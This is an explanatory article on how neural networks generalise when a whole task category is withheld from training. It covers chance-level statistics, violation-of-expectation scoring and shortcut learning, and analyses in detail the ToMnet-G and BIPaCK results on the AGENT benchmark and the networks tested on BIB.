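# How neural networks perform when a whole task category is withheld from training

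## What it means to withhold a category from training

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the right ones. Researchers then test the network on new examples. They usually draw these at random from the same collection as the training examples, so a good score shows only that the network can handle similar examples. In a harder test, researchers withhold every example of one task category from training. The category may be a type of scene, a type of question or a particular combination of parts.

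Suppose a network has to predict which of two dishes a simulated mouse will walk to. Only one dish holds cheese, and the mouse always goes to it. The cheese can be in the nearer or the farther dish, and the room can be open or have a low wall across it, which makes four kinds of trial. The network trains on thousands of examples of three kinds, and by the end it makes no errors on them. On the withheld kind, with a wall and the cheese in the farther dish, it picks the wrong dish every time. The table shows how this can happen.

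| Room | Cheese is in | In training? | Rule A: pick the cheese | Rule B: pick the cheese in open rooms, the nearer dish in walled rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | nearer dish | yes | right | right |
| Open | farther dish | yes | right | right |
| Walled | nearer dish | yes | right | right |
| Walled | farther dish | no | right | wrong |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly. A network with no rule for walled rooms would have performed at chance, getting about half of the withheld trials right.

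### New examples, new combinations, new components

Three different tests can be called generalisation. A new-example test might use an open room again, with the dishes slightly further apart than before. The withheld trials in the table are a new-combination test, because some training trials had walls and others had cheese in the farther dish, but none had both. A component is any part from which a task or input is built, so adding a pool of water to the room would make a new-component test if no training trial had one.

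Only the new-combination test can fairly count as a test of compositional generalisation. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give the condition formally. Let C be the set of combinations, P the set of basic parts and R the set of rules for joining them. A fair test needs

- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅ (no test combination appears in training),
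- P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train (every part and every rule in the test does appear in training).

In their example, a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" has to carry out "jump twice and turn left". *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) likewise requires each possible value of each component to occur somewhere in the training set. The name given to a test is a poor guide to whether it meets this condition. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the related term "combinatorial generalization" has no agreed definition, and that some researchers use it as a synonym for compositional generalization.

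In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to name attributes such as size, shape and colour, and varied how many attributes a test image shared with the closest training image. Almost every model was perfect when all the attributes matched, and none generalised properly to attribute values missing from training. Accuracy on new combinations fell in between, and in most cases rose with the number of shared attributes. Compositional tests therefore vary in difficulty, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the test images were to the training images.

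Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tighten the condition further in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They count a combination as unseen only if it produces an input-output mapping that no training combination produced. For example, sorting some letters and then returning the most common one gives the same output as finding the most common letter and then sorting, so a network trained on one order needs to learn nothing new to handle the other.

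Benchmarks often withhold categories one at a time, in turn. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a set of animated videos about how agents pursue goals, divided into four scenarios. Each scenario is a group of trials that test one idea, such as that agents take efficient routes, and each trial type is a variant within a scenario. In leave-one-type-out testing, researchers train a model on all but one type within a scenario, test it on the missing type, and repeat this for each type. In leave-one-scenario-out testing, they train the model on three scenarios and test it on the fourth, again repeating this for each scenario.

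Neither withholding a trial type nor withholding a whole scenario guarantees a compositional test, one that presents familiar elements in a new combination. One trial type in the efficiency scenario puts a door or a bridge into an obstacle, and a model trained only on that scenario's other types has probably never seen either. Withholding a whole scenario can come closer to a compositional test. For example, the scenario on trading costs against rewards combines preferences and costs, which the other three scenarios cover separately.

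### Chance level and below-chance scores

Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. If each option is right equally often, it is 50% with two options and 12.5% with eight. If one of two options were right on 70% of trials, always choosing it would score 70%. For open-ended answers, chance is practically zero. For example, Pruthi and colleagues use six-letter strings, of which there are 26⁶, or about 309 million.

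Below-chance accuracy means accuracy reliably lower than guessing, and how low it must be depends on the number of test items. On 20 two-way trials, a guesser's number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k correct is C(20, k) / 2²⁰, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 20. The probability of 5 or fewer correct is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or 2.1%, and the probability of 6 or fewer is 5.8%. By the usual 5% standard, then, a score must be 5 or lower to count as below chance, even though 6 correct is only 30%. With 100 trials the threshold is 41 correct, and with 480 it is 221, or 46%. With fewer than five trials, no score can meet the standard, because a guesser gets four out of four wrong 1 time in 16, which is more than 5%.

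The more possible answers a task has, the harder it is to show that a network is doing worse than chance. With eight options, a network must get at least 23 items all wrong before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. With six-letter strings, it must get about 900 million wrong. A score of zero on an open-ended task therefore cannot show whether the network is following a wrong rule or simply doesn't know the answer, so researchers have to examine the errors. Fu and Liu did this and found that when models trained to imitate correct outputs got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced familiar training patterns. This is evidence of a consistent wrong rule, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

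The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, but trials that a program generates from one template may be near-copies of each other. It also covers only one comparison. AGENT has 13 trial types, and if a guesser had a 5% chance of appearing "below chance" on each, it would have about a 49% chance of doing so on at least one.

### Violation of expectation

Some networks predict how a video will continue and never give an answer that could be marked right or wrong. Researchers borrowed a method from infant research to score these networks.

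Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the paradigm to a 1985 experiment by Baillargeon and colleagues. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen stopped at the box after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already seen the full swing many times, and the effect disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path. The researchers concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there.

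Critics have objected that looking times are noisy and may only track what looks new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at visually new events than at the familiar ones that came before. The two effects were similar in size, but one depended on age and the other on prior habituation, which suggests that they are separate. The evidence on publication bias was mixed, so the 2.1-second figure may be somewhat too high.

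Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, adapted the method to machines. A model trains only on videos of possible events, and its prediction error on a test video serves as its "surprise". Impossible videos are left out of training because, as *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains, a model that trained on them might learn to tell them from possible ones by some statistical feature unrelated to physics. Riochet and colleagues also built each set of test videos so that the possible and impossible versions contain exactly the same frames in different orders.

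Matching matters because a cluttered scene is hard to predict whether or not anything impossible happens in it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes the difference in surprise between matched videos as a precise measure of the effect of the physics-breaking event. Pairwise surprise accuracy uses only the sign of that difference. For each pair, the model scores 1 if its surprise is greater for the implausible video than for the plausible one, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is the average score over all pairs, and chance is 50%.

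In AGENT each pair also shares one or more familiarisation videos, which show how the agent behaved earlier. An agent that went to the red object before should go to it again, so the implausible video shows it going to the blue one. The test set has 480 such pairs, and all the training trials show expected behaviour. Shu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the implausible video gets a strictly higher surprise score, so a model that gave every video the same score would get 0% even if it had no wrong rule.

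A comparison can also be correct for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured surprise over the whole video and then only at the place and time of the violation. For one model, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the overall score was right and the local one wrong, so the extra prediction error came from somewhere other than the impossible event. On one concept, directional inertia, all four models stayed below 50% on both measures. In an example from another dataset, surprise at the violation had the wrong sign. Xu and Cai suspect that the possible video was harder to predict because it contained more motion, but they have not tested this.

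### Shortcuts, and what training data leave open

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer on the training data but not on the withheld category. In the mouse example, "nearer dish" is a shortcut for walled rooms. Shu and colleagues found a real one in AGENT. In two trial types, the agent always moved away from the object behind the obstacle that was harder to cross, and a neural network used that cue instead of the agent's preferences.

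A shortcut's effect on the score depends on the withheld category. If the shortcut feature points to the right answer on a fraction q of the withheld trials, a network that relies entirely on that feature scores q. When the feature is irrelevant to the withheld category, q is about one half and the result looks like guessing. When the feature always points to the wrong answer, q is zero. If the feature still works in the withheld category, the score will not reveal the shortcut.

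More training data of the same kinds would not remove the problem. Many different functions, called interpolators, fit every training example exactly but can behave differently elsewhere. If the withheld region contains m possible inputs with two possible answers each, then 2^m different functions agree on all the training data and disagree somewhere in the region. Their average accuracy there is exactly 50%. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives a small example. Given the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8, most people would answer that 7 produces 7. But the rule "leave even numbers alone and subtract 1 from odd ones" fits the pairs just as well, and gives 6. The learner's own tendency to settle on some functions before others, for instance on simpler ones, determines which it chooses.

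### Marcus, Elman and the "training space"

Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time had the wrong tendencies to serve as models of the human mind. He defined the training space as all inputs whose feature values all occur in the training set, and claimed that these networks could not extend a general rule beyond it. In the main demonstration, a network learned to copy ten-digit binary numbers but trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it wrongly output 0 as the last digit. Changing the learning rate or the number of units or layers did not help.

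Marcus traced the failure to the training algorithm, backpropagation, which changes the weights leading out of an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The input unit for the last digit was at zero throughout training, so its weights never changed. The weights into each output unit also adjust independently of what the other output units have learned, so the nine units that had learned to copy did not help the tenth, for which 0 had always been correct. Marcus accepted that always outputting 0 was a reasonable induction from the data, though people make a different one.

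Elman replied at a conference the same year, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, that "outside the training space" can mean two things. The first is an input with a feature the network has never encountered, which is what Marcus meant and amounts to a new-component test. Elman found failure there unremarkable, since cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to them. The second is a familiar item in an unfamiliar role, where Elman thought networks could succeed. Marcus's proof did not rule this out, because it left open how well networks generalise within the training space.

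Elman's evidence came from a network trained to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. The word "boy" never appeared as a direct object in its 1,000 training sentences. After 10,000 training steps, the network nevertheless predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to", because the word had otherwise appeared in the same places as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". With much more training on the same sentences, the prediction faded.

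Marcus had seen something very similar. A network that had learned to treat "Mary" and "Susan" alike at first predicted both after "John blickets", but stopped predicting "Mary" as it trained on "John blickets Susan" alone. Marcus considered this a defect, since a person who keeps hearing about Susan does not become less willing to accept Mary. Elman thought a gap that persists through enough data is evidence of a real restriction, like the one that makes "she disappeared the ice" bad English. Both readings are defensible for language. But in a test that withholds a category, the experimenter created the gap and the general rule still applies to the withheld cases, so longer training could make a network's answers on them worse.

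## Judging an agent's behaviour with one trial type or scenario withheld

AGENT poses the same problem in a richer task than copying digits or predicting words. A model is shown an agent pursuing goals among obstacles and must then predict what the agent will do in a changed scene. Shu and colleagues generated 3,360 trials in a 3D simulator: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing, which form the 480 pairs. The agents are simple shapes, such as cones, that travel to objects past walls, platforms, ramps, chasms, bridges and doors. Every training video shows plausible behaviour, so a model first encounters wasteful or impossible actions in testing.

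Shu and colleagues compared two models with opposite designs. ToMnet-G is a neural network that has to learn from the training videos how agents behave. BIPaCK already contains a planner and a physics simulator, and uses them to infer what an agent wants.

### The four scenarios

In the first scenario, goal preferences, an agent chooses between two objects. Its four trial types vary how hard each object is to reach, both in the familiarisation videos and in the test.

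In the second scenario, action efficiency, the agent's earlier path no longer suits the test scene. For example, if the agent jumped over a wall to reach its target and the wall is now gone, it should go straight to the target. In four of the five types, the implausible agent repeats its old path although a more efficient one is available. In the fifth, type 2.5, the implausible agent also repeats its old path, which now goes through a solid obstacle such as a wall.

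In the third scenario, unobserved constraints, an agent makes a movement that takes extra effort, but the reason is not shown. A viewer should infer that a barrier was in the way. The implausible video either reveals that there was no barrier (Type 3.1) or shows that the agent took an inefficient path past the barrier (Type 3.2).

The fourth scenario covers trade-offs between cost and reward. An agent that works harder for one object than for another presumably wants it more, and should choose it when both are available. In Type 4.1 the two objects are equally hard to reach in the test, and in Type 4.2 the preferred object is easier to reach.

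### How ToMnet-G turns a predicted path into surprise

ToMnet-G descends from ToMnet, which *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) introduced. ToMnet inferred what kind of agent each simulated agent was from its past behaviour in small grid worlds. When given no past behaviour, its predictions favoured no object overall. The paper argued for learning models of other minds because writing them by hand becomes infeasible as tasks grow more complex.

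The "G" stands for graphs. Shu and colleagues represent each scene as a graph, with a node for each item. The model then works in five steps.

1. A graph neural network, which lets each node's description take account of the others, converts every moment of a familiarisation video into numbers.
2. A recurrent network reads these moments in order and condenses the video into a summary. If there are several familiarisation videos, the model pools their summaries.
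3. The model receives the starting state of the test scene and combines it with the summary to predict Δx, the agent's next change of position.
4. It adds this to the current position, x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + Δx, updates the scene and repeats until it has a complete path.
5. It compares the predicted path with the path in the test video. The larger the error, the higher the surprise.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error on plausible videos. The procedure does not prevent the predicted path from crossing a wall, so the network has to learn from examples that paths don't cross walls. If it fails to, the scoring method can turn a single wrong prediction into a long run of wrong answers.

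Suppose the network predicts a straight path to the target in a scene where a wall is in the way. In the plausible video, the agent goes around the wall and averages 0.8 metres from the predicted path. In the implausible video, it goes through the wall and averages 0.1 metres. The implausible video therefore gets the lower surprise score, and the network gets this pair wrong, as it would every similar pair.

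### How BIPaCK infers what an agent wants

BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) infers what an agent wants from the path it takes, the reverse of planning a path to get what the agent wants. It assumes that an agent prefers paths with high utility, U = R − C, where R is the reward from the object the agent reaches and C is the cost of the movement.

For each trial, the model rebuilds the scene in its physics simulator and tries many possible values for the agent's rewards and costs. For each set of values, the planner produces the path an agent with those values would take. The likelihood of the values is proportional to exp(−βD), where D is the distance between that path and the one in the familiarisation video, and β controls how sharply the likelihood falls as D grows. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior probabilities. The model then plans again in the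 test scene with the values that now look probable, and its surprise is the expected distance between the planned path and the actual one.

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) built a compact model that works on the same principle. They applied it to a stimulus from a 2003 infant study by Csibra and colleagues, in which an agent jumps on its way to a target while the space beneath the jump is hidden. The simulated agent gains 1 unit of utility for reaching the goal and loses some for the effort it uses. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), so it usually picks the best one.

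Some invented numbers show how the inference goes. Let walking cost 0.2 and jumping 0.6, and let β be 5.

- Without a wall, both actions reach the goal, so walking has a utility of 0.8 and jumping 0.4. The agent jumps about 12% of the time.
- With a wall, walking costs effort and fails, for a utility of −0.2, while jumping still has a utility of 0.4. The agent jumps about 95% of the time.

An observer who thinks a wall is 50% likely and then sees a jump should raise that probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 89%. The third AGENT scenario requires this kind of inference.

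Chandra and colleagues also modelled a 2017 study by Liu and colleagues that resembles the fourth scenario. An agent jumped a low wall to reach object A but declined to jump a medium one. For object B it jumped the medium wall but declined a high one. If the agent jumps only when the reward exceeds the cost, then

cost(low) < R(A) < cost(medium) < R(B) < cost(high),

so the agent must value B more. The model predicted that the agent would choose B, as the study's subjects had expected. It needed no training examples of walls or choices, because the relation between effort and reward was already in its assumptions.

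### Scores in the four generalisation tests

When training included every trial type, both models scored about as well as a single human rater, who was right on 91% of pairs. Their scores were much further apart when some data was withheld from training.

| Model | Trained on every type | One type withheld | One scenario withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| BIPaCK | 96% | 94% | 94% |

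The two remaining tests withhold much more. In one, a model trains on a single trial type and is tested on the other types in the same scenario. In the other, it trains on a single scenario and is tested on the other three. Shu and colleagues found that ToMnet-G generalised well in some cases and did no better than chance in others. BIPaCK also had some failures on these tests. The single-type test partly duplicates the test that withholds one type, because the third and fourth scenarios have only two types each, and withholding one leaves a single type for training.

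ToMnet-G's 65% is an average of very uneven results. There are about 37 test pairs per type on average, but the decimals in the published scores suggest that the counts range from 20 to 60. Weighting each type's score by these inferred counts reproduces the overall 90% and 65%, which supports the inference. With the counts, each score can also be tested against guessing, at the usual 5% significance level in each direction.

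| Trial type | Likely test pairs | ToMnet-G, trained on every type | ToMnet-G, this type withheld | Withheld score compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1: objects equally hard to reach throughout | 30 | 57% | 50% | no clear difference |
| 1.2: equal at first, preferred object easier in the test | 40 | 100% | 90% | above |
| 1.3: preferred object harder at first, equal in the test | 30 | 67% | 63% | no clear difference |
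| 1.4: preferred object harder at first, easier in the test | 40 | 100% | 88% | above |
| 2.1: obstacle gone | 20 | 95% | 90% | above |
| 2.2: obstacle out of the way | 20 | 100% | 75% | above |
| 2.3: smaller obstacle | 20 | 95% | 45% | no clear difference |
| 2.4: different kind of obstacle | 40 | 100% | 90% | above |
| 2.5: old path now goes through a solid obstacle | 20 | 100% | 5% | below |
| 3.1: no barrier in the implausible video | 40 | 93% | 58% | no clear difference |
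| 3.2: inefficient path in the implausible video | 60 | 87% | 77% | above |
| 4.1: objects equally hard to reach in the test | 60 | 82% | 48% | no clear difference |
| 4.2: preferred object easier in the test | 60 | 97% | 48% | no clear difference |

With 37 pairs, a score of 13 or lower (35%) counts as below chance and a score of 24 or higher (65%) counts as above it. With 20 pairs the limits are 5 and 15, and with 60 they are 23 and 37. By this measure, ToMnet-G was above chance on six withheld types and indistinguishable from guessing on six more.

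Only Type 2.5 was reliably below chance. Its score of 5% on 20 pairs means one correct answer, and a guesser would do that badly about 1 time in 50,000. The chance that a guesser would score so low on at least one of the 13 types is still only about 1 in 3,800. The exact number of pairs matters little, because a score of 5% on 37 pairs would be even less likely by guessing. The calculation does not show that a second copy of the network with different starting weights would fail in the same way.

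Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. The 45% on Type 2.3 is 9 correct out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 23% to 68%. The 48% on Type 4.2 is 29 correct out of 60, which gives a narrower range of about 35% to 62%.

### Predicting a path through a wall

ToMnet-G scored 5% on Type 2.5 when only that type was withheld from training. It scored 100% when training included Type 2.5, so the network could represent what those trials require.

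A likely explanation is that a network could do well on the other four efficiency types in training by predicting a path that is as straight as possible. In those types, the plausible agent goes straight to its target when the obstacle is gone or out of the way. A different kind of obstacle can also leave a straight route open, through a door or across a bridge. Only the smaller obstacle in Type 2.3 clearly has to be crossed, and even there the plausible path is more direct than the earlier one. In Type 2.5 the implausible agent is the one that goes straight, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer on nearly every pair.

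This explanation is an inference from the scores and the design of the trials. Drawing the network's predicted paths would show directly whether they cross the obstacle. A local measure, like the one Xu and Cai used for video models, would also help, because the error where the path meets the wall would be more informative than the error over the entire path.

When Shu and colleagues withheld the whole efficiency scenario, the score on Type 2.5 rose from 5% to 85%. The two tests used networks trained on different data. The network that scored 5% trained only on the remaining efficiency types, while the one that scored 85% trained on the other three scenarios. If the training trials are spread over the types in the same way as the test pairs, the first network had about 400 trials and the second about 1,440.

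The second network's data differed in both amount and content, with more data than the first. Its results on Type 2.1, where the obstacle is gone, suggest that the difference in content mattered.

| Trial type | Trained on every type | Only this type withheld | Whole scenario withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1: obstacle gone | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| 2.5: old path now goes through a solid obstacle | 100% | 5% | 85% |

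Having more examples was probably not the only reason for the improvement, because the same network did much worse on Type 2.1. A better explanation is that each training set favoured a different kind of path. The remaining efficiency trials favoured straight paths. The other three scenarios include agents that go around or over obstacles, which helps when an obstacle is in the way but does not teach a network to drop a detour once the obstacle has gone. The 35% is 7 correct out of 20, which could be guessing, so it does not show that the network learned a reversed rule.

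*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), which presents a similar benchmark, describes the differences between AGENT's training and test sets as "relatively minor". That is a reasonable description of the scenes, since Type 2.5 uses obstacles and targets much like those in the other efficiency trials. But a small change in a scene can reverse the answer a shortcut gives, and here ToMnet-G went from perfect to almost always wrong.

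### Choosing the easier object

ToMnet-G scored 90% on Type 1.2 and 88% on Type 1.4 even when the type being tested was withheld from training. These scores don't necessarily show that it generalised about preferences. Only these two types have the obstacle cue, where the agent always moves away from the harder obstacle, so a network can predict the agent's behaviour while ignoring the agent's past choices.

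Types 1.1 and 1.3 remove this cue by making the objects equally hard to reach, so only the agent's past choices show where it will go. ToMnet-G, trained on every type, scored 57% and 67% on these two. The first score is within the range of guessing and the second is only just above it. BIPaCK scored 97% and 100%, so the videos contained enough information to identify the preferred object.

Withholding Type 1.2 or Type 1.4 did not expose the shortcut, because the network could still learn the obstacle cue from whichever of the two remained. To expose it, AGENT would need trials in which the preferred object is harder to reach but still worth the effort. In those trials, the obstacle cue would indicate the wrong object, and a network that relied on it would score well below 50%.

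The same cue, that agents go to the easier object, probably explains a second case in which withholding more data raised the score. ToMnet-G's accuracy on Type 4.2 was 97% with everything in training, 48% with only that type withheld and 95% with the whole scenario withheld. The network that scored 48% had trained on Type 4.1 alone, where both objects are equally hard to reach in the test, so it could not learn the cue. The network that scored 95% had trained on the goal-preferences scenario, including Types 1.2 and 1.4, where the cue works perfectly, and the cue also works in Type 4.2.

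Alternatively, this network may have learned about preferences from one scenario and about costs from another, and then combined them. Such compositional generalisation should also have helped on Type 4.1, but the network scored only 55% there, no better than guessing. Because Type 4.1 lacks the easier-object cue, the gap between the two types favours the shortcut explanation, although only trials in which the cue conflicts with the preference could show which explanation is right.

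Types 2.5 and 4.2 also explain why ToMnet-G's overall score is, unexpectedly, higher with a whole scenario withheld than with one type withheld. When these two types are excluded from the calculation, which uses the inferred numbers of pairs, the network scores about 70% with one type withheld and 67% with a scenario withheld.

### Planning and physics as a remedy

BIPaCK's score fell by only two percentage points when Shu and colleagues withheld a type or a scenario. They concluded that a model needs a representation of how agents plan, either learned or built in, that combines utilities with basic knowledge of objects and physics. Built-in knowledge was enough for most of AGENT, and ToMnet-G did not learn that knowledge from these training sets.

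However, the test differed between the two models. Withholding Type 2.5 removed ToMnet-G's best evidence that agents cannot pass through walls, whereas BIPaCK's simulator treats walls as solid whatever the training set contains. BIPaCK's high score therefore shows that the rule transfers once a model has it.

BIPaCK's assumptions also match how AGENT's videos were made, since a planner produced the agents' paths and BIPaCK uses a planner to explain them. Real people and animals have habits, make mistakes and change their minds, so a model that assumes efficient planning could be confidently wrong about them. AGENT has no trials that would reveal this. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) later used the benchmark's planner to generate about 900 demonstrations of agents going to objects of a given colour or shape.

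Another limitation is that BIPaCK needs accurate 3D states: where each object is, how large it is and how the agent moves. AGENT supplies this information with its videos, but a vision system working from ordinary camera footage would have to estimate it. If that system put a wall half a metre from its true position, the planner would produce a path that suits the wrong layout. ToMnet-G also starts from a structured description of the scene, so comparing the two does not test how well either would work on raw video.

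Even with accurate states, BIPaCK made mistakes on Type 2.3, where the test obstacle is smaller than the original. It scored 85% with every type in training, its lowest result in that condition, and 80% with Type 2.3 withheld. These scores are probably 17 and 16 correct out of 20, a difference of one pair. The errors plausibly occur because jumps over a low wall and a slightly higher one look alike, so a small inaccuracy in the simulated movement can reverse the order of the two surprise scores. ToMnet-G scored 95% on Type 2.3 when it had trained on that type, so a learned model can fit such details more closely when it has examples of them.

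Xu and Cai trace the theory behind BIPaCK's physics to the proposal that people understand physical events by running approximate simulations in their heads. They also describe ADEPT, a 2019 model that combines coarse descriptions of objects with probabilistic physical inference. Knowledge of physics may not have to be built in. V-JEPA, the model in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, learns by predicting an abstract representation of the next frames, without hard-wired object contours or similar intermediate steps.

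Physics learned in this way can still have gaps. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tested V-JEPA on a scene in which a ball disappears behind a moving screen. When the ball should have reappeared, the model's surprise was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. Its context was long enough to include the ball's disappearance, but it seems to have been unable to use information from almost 200 frames earlier. This is only one scene, and the objects in it have no goals. To replace what is built into BIPaCK, a learned model would need both reliable physics and an account of planning.

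Other researchers have tried to make the built-in approach less laborious. Chandra and colleagues say that models combining social and physical reasoning, including the work by Shu and colleagues, typically run to thousands of lines of code in which the physics and the planning are tightly mixed. In their own model, one short program describes the agent's body for an existing physics engine, and another describes its knowledge and choices in memo, a programming language for reasoning about minds. A programmer can therefore change the obstacle without changing the theory of how agents choose.

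A language model can supply some of the specific facts that each situation still requires. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) prompts a language model for an agent's possible goals, the costs of its actions, whether it can see the whole map and how rational it is. Chandra and colleagues built a prototype that gives a language model the memo manual and lets it write the entire program. In one test problem, a man in San Diego buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The language model listed the campuses and estimated how attractive it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each. The memo program then inferred that the friend was probably not at nearby Irvine.

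This division of labour reduces the hand-coding while keeping the planning rule fixed, so a new combination of goals and obstacles would not require new training. But if the language model's description of the situation left out a wall or misjudged the effort a jump takes, the inference would go wrong even with a sound planning rule. Chandra and colleagues present the prototype as a proof of concept. Their examples show that such a system can assemble a suitable model, but the researchers do not measure how often it would do so across withheld trials like AGENT's.

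## Combining separate lessons about agents into new tasks

AGENT's tests withhold part of the benchmark from training, while the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) withholds all of its test tasks. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Kanishk Gandhi and three colleagues at New York University, divides basic knowledge about agents among four training tasks. The test tasks are meant to require a model to combine what it learned from those four.

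BIB's videos show a 10 × 10 grid from above, in which plain coloured shapes stand for agents and objects. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials followed by a test trial. All the training episodes have plausible endings.

| Training task | Episodes | What happens | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 10,000 | An agent travels to the only object, which is in varying places | How agents move and get around barriers |
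| Preference without navigation | 10,000 | Two objects lie very close to the agent, which keeps choosing the same one | Agents have consistent preferences |
| Multiple agents | 4,000 | One object lies close to the agent, and a new agent takes over partway through | Different agents can appear in one episode |
| Instrumental action | 4,000 | A green barrier encloses the agent, which puts a key in a lock to remove it and then goes to an object | Keys remove green barriers |

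In the preference test, an agent crosses the grid to one of two objects. During training, agents cross the grid only when there is a single object, and choose between two objects only when both are beside them. A model therefore has to combine what it learned about navigation in one task with what it learned about preference in another.

BIB has one fixed split between training and test tasks, while AGENT has many. Gandhi and colleagues, who created BIB, argue that it is the stronger test of abstract knowledge. A network that learns to copy an agent's moves did worse on BIB than on AGENT, which they think is probably because only BIB demands systematic generalisation. They still regard the benchmarks as complementary. Two of AGENT's creators, Dan Gutfreund and Joshua Tenenbaum, later wrote *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* with Tan, Gothoskar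 and colleagues (2022). The paper treats both benchmarks as evidence that networks with few built-in assumptions often fail to generalise as people do.

AGENT can show that a network succeeds on a trial type after training on it and fails without that training, as with ToMnet-G's fall from 100% to 5%. BIB offers no training episodes for its test tasks, so a network that scores low might have failed even with examples. AGENT is harder to use, however. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, wanted to test their network on it but found no published code, and they had great difficulty reproducing the results from the paper alone.

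### How the first networks scored

Like AGENT's ToMnet-G, the three networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested are based on ToMnet. Two of them use behavioural cloning (BC), so they predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP encodes randomly chosen moments from the familiarisation trials separately and averages the encodings, while BC-RNN reads the moments in order. The third network, Video-RNN, also reads them in order but predicts the whole next frame. For all three, Gandhi and colleagues measured surprise at a video as the largest error at any step, because the average error gave lower scores.

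The table gives the pairwise surprise accuracy of each network in per cent, with chance at 50%.

| Test | Plausible video | Implausible video | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent goes to its usual object in a new place | Agent goes to the other object in the usual place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | New agent goes to the object the first agent passed over | First agent goes to that object | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
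| Inaccessible goal | Barriers enclose the usual object and the agent goes to the other | Agent goes to the other although both are accessible | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: path control | Agent takes an efficient path after the barrier changes | Agent repeats its old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: time control | Agent takes an efficient path | Agent takes an inefficient path of the same duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
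| Efficiency: irrational agent | Agent that always took detours takes one | Agent that was always efficient takes a detour | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | Agent goes straight to the object | Agent goes to the key | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | Agent goes straight to the object | Agent goes to the key | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | Barrier blocks the object and the agent goes to the key | Barrier does not block it, but the agent goes to the key | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

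The networks had learned their training tasks. When Gandhi and colleagues tested the two BC networks on episodes of those tasks held out from training, the predicted moves were typically off by about three to five pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide. A fourth network, which also received a reward signal based on the agent's distance from its goal, scored 45.7% on the preference test, so the extra information did not help.

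With 1,000 pairs, a score must be 47.3% or lower to be significantly below chance at the usual 5% level. The BC-RNN and Video-RNN scores on the preference test are therefore consistent with guessing, while the BC-MLP score is far below chance.

### Going to the usual place

BC-MLP scores low because of how the preference test works. Suppose an agent goes to a heart on the left eight times and ignores a star on the right. The test scene then swaps the two objects. In the plausible video, the agent goes to the heart, now on the right. In the implausible video, it repeats its earlier movement to the left and reaches the star.

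A network that has learned "this agent goes left" makes a smaller error on the implausible video than on the plausible one, so it gets the pair wrong. A network that relied only on location would score 0%. A network would match BC-MLP's 26.3% if it used location on about 47% of pairs and guessed on the rest, though other mixtures of rules would give the same score.

The design comes from a 1998 study by Woodward. Infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. As in the 1985 screen experiment, visual novelty cannot explain the result.

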